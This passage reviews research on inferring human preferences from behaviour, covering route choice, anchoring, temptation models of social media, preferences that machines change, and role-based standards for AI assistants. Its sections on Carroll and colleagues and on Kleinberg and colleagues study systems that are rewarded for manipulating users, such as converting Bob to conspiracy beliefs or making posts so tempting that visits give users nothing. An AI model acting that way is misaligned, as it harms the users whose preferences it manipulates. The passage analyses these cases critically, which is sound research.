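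Tran and colleagues recommend putting each kind of fact in its own part of the model. A road that someone can't use should be left out of that person's options, since even a very large penalty leaves it available. Errors in GPS records belong in a model of how the data were collected, and congestion belongs in the environment. Only the remaining trade-offs should go into the reward function. This approach would have suited the Nottingham gate. But trips alone don't show whether someone dislikes a road or can't use it, so the approach also requires information such as traffic rules, surveys or repeated observations of the same person in different circumstances.

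### Which evidence supports which claim

A model that is good enough for one purpose can be useless for another, so Tran and colleagues specify which test each claim should pass.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| People here will take this route | Accurate predictions of new trips, preferably by other travellers or to other destinations |
| An hour is worth this much to travellers | Differences in price and time that are unrelated to travellers' own circumstances |
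| The reward function works in other cities | Accurate predictions on a whole road network that played no part in training |
| Travellers will respond to a toll or closure in this way | Accurate predictions after the change from a model fitted before it, allowing for new traffic conditions |

Barnes and colleagues give strong evidence for the claim about prediction, but their test was fairly easy because splitting the trips by date lets the same commuter appear in both the training and the test data. Tran and colleagues describe a harder test by Zhao and Liang (2023), who predicted the routes of Shanghai taxis to destinations left out of training. This harder test supports using a reward function for new trips in the same city, but not under a new transport policy.

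Measuring the value of time requires a different kind of study. *Peak-Hour Road Congestion Pricing* (Kreindler, 2024) reports an experiment with 497 commuters in Bangalore, whose phones recorded their trips. For 254 of them, Kreindler drew a circle on their usual route and charged them for driving through it. The baseline charge was 80 or 160 rupees, and avoiding it meant a detour of 3 to 14 minutes. Kreindler randomized the size of each person's charge and the week it applied, so neither depended on circumstances such as school runs or broken cars.

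The charges made commuters use the detour 27 percentage points more often. Kreindler estimated from such responses that commuters value an hour of travel time at 595 rupees, or about $9. At that rate, avoiding an 80-rupee charge is worth an 8-minute detour.

Even this estimate mixes what commuters wanted with what they believed. Kreindler measured the detours with travel times from Google Maps, but the commuters overestimated the differences between routes. If they thought a 10-minute detour took 15 minutes, their true value of an hour would be only about 400 rupees. Many commuters also kept using the detour after the charges ended, so Kreindler added a cost of switching routes to the model. The participants were nearly all men and made up only 6 per cent of the eligible drivers whom the surveyors approached.

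The experiment also shows why ordinary trip records aren't enough. A typical commuter's departure time varied by about half an hour from day to day. That could mean commuters don't much mind when they arrive, or that they have strict appointments at different times. Kreindler proves in a simplified model that it's impossible to tell which explanation is right from departure times alone. A peak-hour charge makes it possible, because flexible commuters will move to any cheaper time while inflexible ones will barely move. In the morning, commuters who faced the charge left only three or four minutes earlier on average.

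A model that forecasts a toll's effect on a whole city must also account for the traffic that the toll removes. Kreindler's simulation does this and predicts that the best possible peak charges would shorten the average trip in Bangalore from 37.5 to 35 minutes. An experiment on a few hundred drivers can't check that figure. Tran and colleagues summarise twelve studies of learned travel choices, but do not report that any of them predicted how travellers responded to a real toll or closure.

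Closures can reveal errors in route choice that no record of ordinary trips would show. In February 2014, a two-day strike closed 171 of the 270 London Underground stations for at least part of the time. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, used travel-card data to follow 18,113 regular commuters before and after the strike. Some had made exactly the same journey every morning before it. Within this group, disrupted commuters were 1.2 to 5.4 percentage points more likely than the others to be using a different route a week later, depending on how the researchers defined disruption.

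Larcom and colleagues prefer the highest figure, which counts everyone who changed their journey during the strike. But this group may include people who like to vary their route anyway. Counting only commuters whose usual station closed gives 2.6 points, but leaves out people who had to change their journey because a connecting station was shut.

Some of these commuters had kept to their old routes only because they hadn't found a better one, but an observer who had learned rewards from the trips before the strike would have concluded that they all preferred those routes. The effect was stronger in areas where the Tube map distorts distances more, which suggests that the map had misled some commuters. Most commuters went back to their old routes, so habitual trips may still be a good guide to what the majority want.

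Google could run a similar test with its own records, because roads close every day. Researchers could train a model on trips made before a closure, use it to predict where drivers would go instead, and compare the prediction with the routes taken by drivers whose suggestions had been randomised. Barnes and colleagues report no such test, and outsiders can't run it because privacy rules prevent Google from releasing the trips.

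## Is there a fixed preference behind the behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a person already has a reward function and that the only difficulty is finding it. If people don't have one, better data and better models of error won't help find it. There are several reasons to doubt that they do, some much stronger than others.

### Preferences made up while choosing

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products. The students first wrote down whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay for it. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, so the students had a reason to be honest.

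| Product | Average price, lowest fifth of numbers | Average price, highest fifth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 | 3.5 |
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 | 3.0 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 | 3.2 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 | 3.2 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 | 2.3 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 | 2.2 |

The students' rankings were much more stable than their prices. More than 95 per cent valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with only a range of acceptable prices. Their first decision within that range is close to arbitrary, but they remember it and make later decisions consistent with it.

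Lack of information doesn't explain the effect. In a second experiment, 132 people heard an unpleasant noise before pricing it, so they knew exactly what they would have to endure. Those first asked about hearing it again for 50 cents went on to demand 60 cents on average, while those first asked about 10 cents demanded 40.

Suppose a driver would find any price from £1 to £4 reasonable for saving ten minutes. If the first toll they meet is £3 and they happen to pay it, they will then act as if an hour is worth at least £18. If the first toll is £1.50 and they happen to refuse it, they will act as if an hour is worth at most £9. In both cases the driver's later choices are consistent, and an observer will take them as evidence of a preference the driver already had before the first toll.

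Later experiments have produced mixed results. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, had 316 people roll a die to set a price for a bottle of wine, decide whether to sell at that price, and then state the lowest price they would accept. The 20% of people with the highest rolls asked for only 7% more than the 20% with the lowest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, found clear effects among 392 students, and differences in procedure didn't explain why some earlier studies had found none.

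*Anchoring in economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies, found a moderate effect, smaller than early studies had reported. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which covers judgements of all kinds, found a large effect overall but a weaker one, or none, when the number was obviously random. Irrelevant numbers therefore probably do change the prices people give, but by less than the factor of three found in the original experiment.

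This evidence casts doubt on exact money values, such as the value of an hour of someone's time, but much less on rankings. An observer could report a range of values rather than a single figure. Repeated choices are weaker evidence of a fixed preference than they seem, because a commuter who copies an earlier choice every morning adds hundreds of trips to the record without reconsidering that choice.

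### Wanting two things at once

Someone who has eaten most of a bowl of crisps at a party may want the host to refill it or to take it away. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use this example in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* to introduce a model of social media users. Each user has an impulsive side and a considered side. If a post tempts the impulsive side, the user goes on to the next post automatically. Otherwise, the considered side decides whether to stay. The considered side also decides whether to open the app at all.

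Let v be the average value of a post to the considered side, and W the value of whatever else the user could do in that time. After each post, the considered side still wants more with probability q. Each post tempts the impulsive side with probability p. Once the considered side has had enough, every further post costs it W. On average, a visit gives

benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

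posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the benefit would be negative, the user stays away. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its posts more tempting, with v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8.

| Chance that a post tempts the user (p) | Posts viewed per visit | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 in 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 in 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 5 in 6 | 10 | 0 |
| 9 in 10 | None, because the user quits | 0 |

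A platform that maximises viewing will settle on 5 in 6, where the user gains nothing from the visit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens when temptation is the only thing the platform varies. The platform in their model wants to make users happy and treats long visits as a sign that they are, which would be correct if p were zero. With p at zero and q at 0.9, users would also view 10 posts on average, but the benefit would be 10. The platform can't distinguish these two cases by the average length of a visit.

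This model still contains a preference to infer, that of the considered side, and some behaviour reveals it. A user who deletes the app after months of long visits has probably concluded that the visits aren't worthwhile. A platform can also ask users directly. But Kleinberg and colleagues make a normative assumption that the considered side's wants are the real ones. This is plausible in the case of crisps, but less so for someone who plans to work every evening and keeps getting drawn into good conversations with friends.

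A person may also have more than two kinds of competing preference. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research that separates momentary wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values, any of which can conflict with the others.

### Preferences that the machine changes

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process so that the reward function depends on the person's state of mind, which the AI system's actions can change. In the paper's main example, the system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them and rates the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one at +100. If the system does nothing, the reward is 0.

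Suppose the system scores each step by what Bob wants at that step. Showing him conspiracy theories for n steps then earns

−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2)

This is positive whenever n is 3 or more, so the best policy is to convert Bob. The system never misreads him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective.

Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him here. But if Bob had been a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would try to keep him a conspiracy theorist even after he lost interest. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible standards and find a problem with each.

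| Preferences used to score the machine's actions | Problem |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards the machine for changing them |
| Those the person ends up with | Rewards changing them even more strongly |
| Those the person started with | Can prevent the person from changing their mind |
| Those the person would have had without the machine | Gives no credit for helping the person develop further |
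| Those at each moment, if the machine leaves their development unchanged | Often permits almost nothing |
| Those at the next step only | Still rewards clickbait, and makes the machine less capable |
| One set that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| All that the person could come to have, each of which must find the machine at least as good as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

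The mathematics doesn't show which standard to use. Suppose the system offers piano lessons instead of conspiracy theories, and Bob dislikes them at first but comes to love them. The numbers could be identical, yet many people would want the system to encourage him.

Preference change matters less over short periods. A driver's feelings about left turns are unlikely to change during a 13-minute trip, so a fixed reward function is a reasonable approximation for a single route. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any definition of the best policy will be satisfactory for a system that advises someone for years. They are still cautiously optimistic, because even without a theory of which wants count, people often help friends whose wants are changing.

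### Values that don't fit on one scale

A reward function assigns each option a number, so it must rank one of any two options higher or rank them equally. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a choice that may not fit this. Someone can stay in a democracy at serious risk of poverty, or emigrate to a country with material security but no political freedom. They may prefer neither option and yet not consider them equally good.

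One way to test whether someone who is torn between two options values them exactly equally is to improve one option slightly. If they did, an extra £50 a year abroad would make them prefer going abroad. If they are just as torn as before, no pair of numbers describes how they value the two options.

Behaviour tends to hide such gaps because people have to do something. If people in this position split evenly, a noisily rational model will assign the options equal value. The model then predicts that a small improvement to one option, worth a tenth of the noise scale, will move the split from 50 to 52.5 per cent. An observer would need well over a thousand choices to notice that the split hadn't moved, and few people emigrate more than once or twice.

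A partial solution is to keep the values separate, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do by giving each value its own reward. This makes the trade-offs visible, but each person's weights still combine the rewards into a single number when the system has to act. *The Specification Trap* argues that every such method faces this problem. To act, a machine must weigh the values somehow, choose arbitrarily or ask a person, and asking about every decision is impractical. However, a machine could ask only about hard choices, which are uncommon in everyday life.

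A single number also leaves out why someone wants something. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine because she wants to avoid the flu. An observer may wrongly conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. Suppose that flu is worth −100 to her and that the vaccine cuts her risk from 10 to 4 per cent. The vaccine is then worth 0.06 × 100 = 6. If she later becomes immune, it is worth nothing, but a machine that recorded 6 as the reward for vaccination would still book vaccinations for her.

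A Markov decision process can represent Miriam correctly by attaching the reward to the flu and deriving the vaccine's value from the transition probabilities. But her behaviour would also fit a reward attached directly to the vaccine, as in potential shaping. De Font-Reaulx nevertheless thinks that people's values are easier to learn because some derive from others. We can tell that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom without watching them run away from one, because it would threaten their health, which they almost certainly value. On this view, the structure of people's values is more informative than a list of rewards, and an observer can use it to predict what they would want in situations they have never faced.

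### Can economists remove the errors?

Economists usually judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences. If people's choices depend on irrelevant numbers and passing temptations, economists need to decide which choices to count. Many try to separate preferences from mistakes by reconstructing the preferences a person would have acted on after reasoning correctly, an approach critics call preference purification.

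The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious criterion. One option is better for a person than another only if the person never picks the second when both are available, whatever the circumstances. Suppose a student will pay up to $16 for a keyboard after thinking of a low number and up to $56 after thinking of a high one. Then buying it for $10 is better for the student than going without, and buying it for $70 is worse. At $30 neither option ranks above the other, because the student would buy the keyboard after thinking of the high number but not after the low one. Bernheim and Rangel let economists narrow such gaps by discarding choices that other evidence shows to be mistaken, for example because the person misunderstood the options.

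In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that purification treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, where the agent holds the true preferences and the shell produces the errors. But nobody has explained how this inner agent would think, or shown that it exists. In the keyboard example, there may be no price the student would have named without irrelevant influences.

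The objection is weaker for simple factual errors. The commuter who overestimates tailbacks wants to get to work quickly, and nobody has to imagine an inner commuter to see that correct information would help them do that.

*The econ within or the econ above* defends purification by distinguishing two senses of rationality. Procedural rationality concerns how a person reasons, while structural rationality concerns whether the person's attitudes fit together. If purified preferences only have to be structurally rational, they don't require an inner agent. This answers the complaint about psychology, but requiring coherence may not produce a unique answer, since the student could value the keyboard at $16 or at $56 and be coherent either way.

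Infante and colleagues want policy to make choosing easier for people, rather than to satisfy preferences that economists have reconstructed. A navigation app can do this by showing accurate times for both roads and leaving the decision to the driver. This approach gives less guidance to a machine that has to act for people without asking them.

### From what people want to what a machine should do

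Even a machine that knew exactly what someone wanted would have to decide whether to provide it. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of a person who smokes only because they wrongly believe it does little harm. A machine that knew their preferences perfectly would still have to choose between helping them get the cigarettes they want and acting on what they would want if they knew the facts.

Better information doesn't resolve every case. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people adapt their preferences to what is available, including under oppression, so someone may sincerely want very little. Other people's interests also matter, since a driver may want to cut through a street full of schoolchildren, or an angry person may want help hurting someone.

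There is a good case for usually giving people what they want, because they tend to know their own interests better than anyone else and a machine that wrongly overrides them can do a lot of damage. But this is a moral and practical argument about how to treat people, and it could be right or wrong whatever their behaviour shows about their preferences.

Kanwal and Tran point out that schools and health services already shape preferences deliberately, such as by teaching fairness or discouraging smoking. They propose judging AI systems by how the systems affect people's preferences over time, including whether people endorse the changes on reflection. Endorsement alone is a weak test, because Bob the conspiracy theorist is happy with what the system did to him. The proposal also requires limits on manipulation, so it needs a definition of manipulation that doesn't depend on Bob's later approval.

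### Narrow tasks and the role of an assistant

Most of these objections are weak against a reward function for a narrow task. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who reject preferences as the general target for AI, accept that scalar rewards can work for buying groceries or planning travel, where people usually know how to weigh time against comfort and their deep values don't conflict. *The Specification Trap* also grants that a fixed specification is often adequate for a limited tool that people monitor.

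Google Maps fits this description well, but its reward function wouldn't necessarily suit a different task. Someone who hurries to work may want the slow coastal road on holiday, so weights learned from commuting could work poorly for planning a holiday, and worse for deciding where to live.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a different target for general assistants, the standards appropriate to the machine's role. They argue that developers already do something like this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, developers typically ask people which of a model's answers is more helpful or truthful, rather than which they personally want. The resulting comparisons are therefore evidence about a standard for good answers.

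Under this proposal, the people affected by an assistant would agree on what a good assistant does. It would help the person deciding whether to emigrate understand the options, without pretending to know which is better. It would let people's values change without manipulating them, and it might refuse to help someone harm others. It would follow the agreed standard, rather than the preferences of either version of Bob, when deciding whether to show him conspiracy theories.

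Some of the difficulties remain under this proposal. People disagree about what good assistance is, and their judgements about it may depend on wording and context just as their prices do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept that an assistant would still have to learn each user's preferences. Even with a perfect standard for assistants, a navigation app would have to learn how many minutes a particular driver would give up to avoid a turn.
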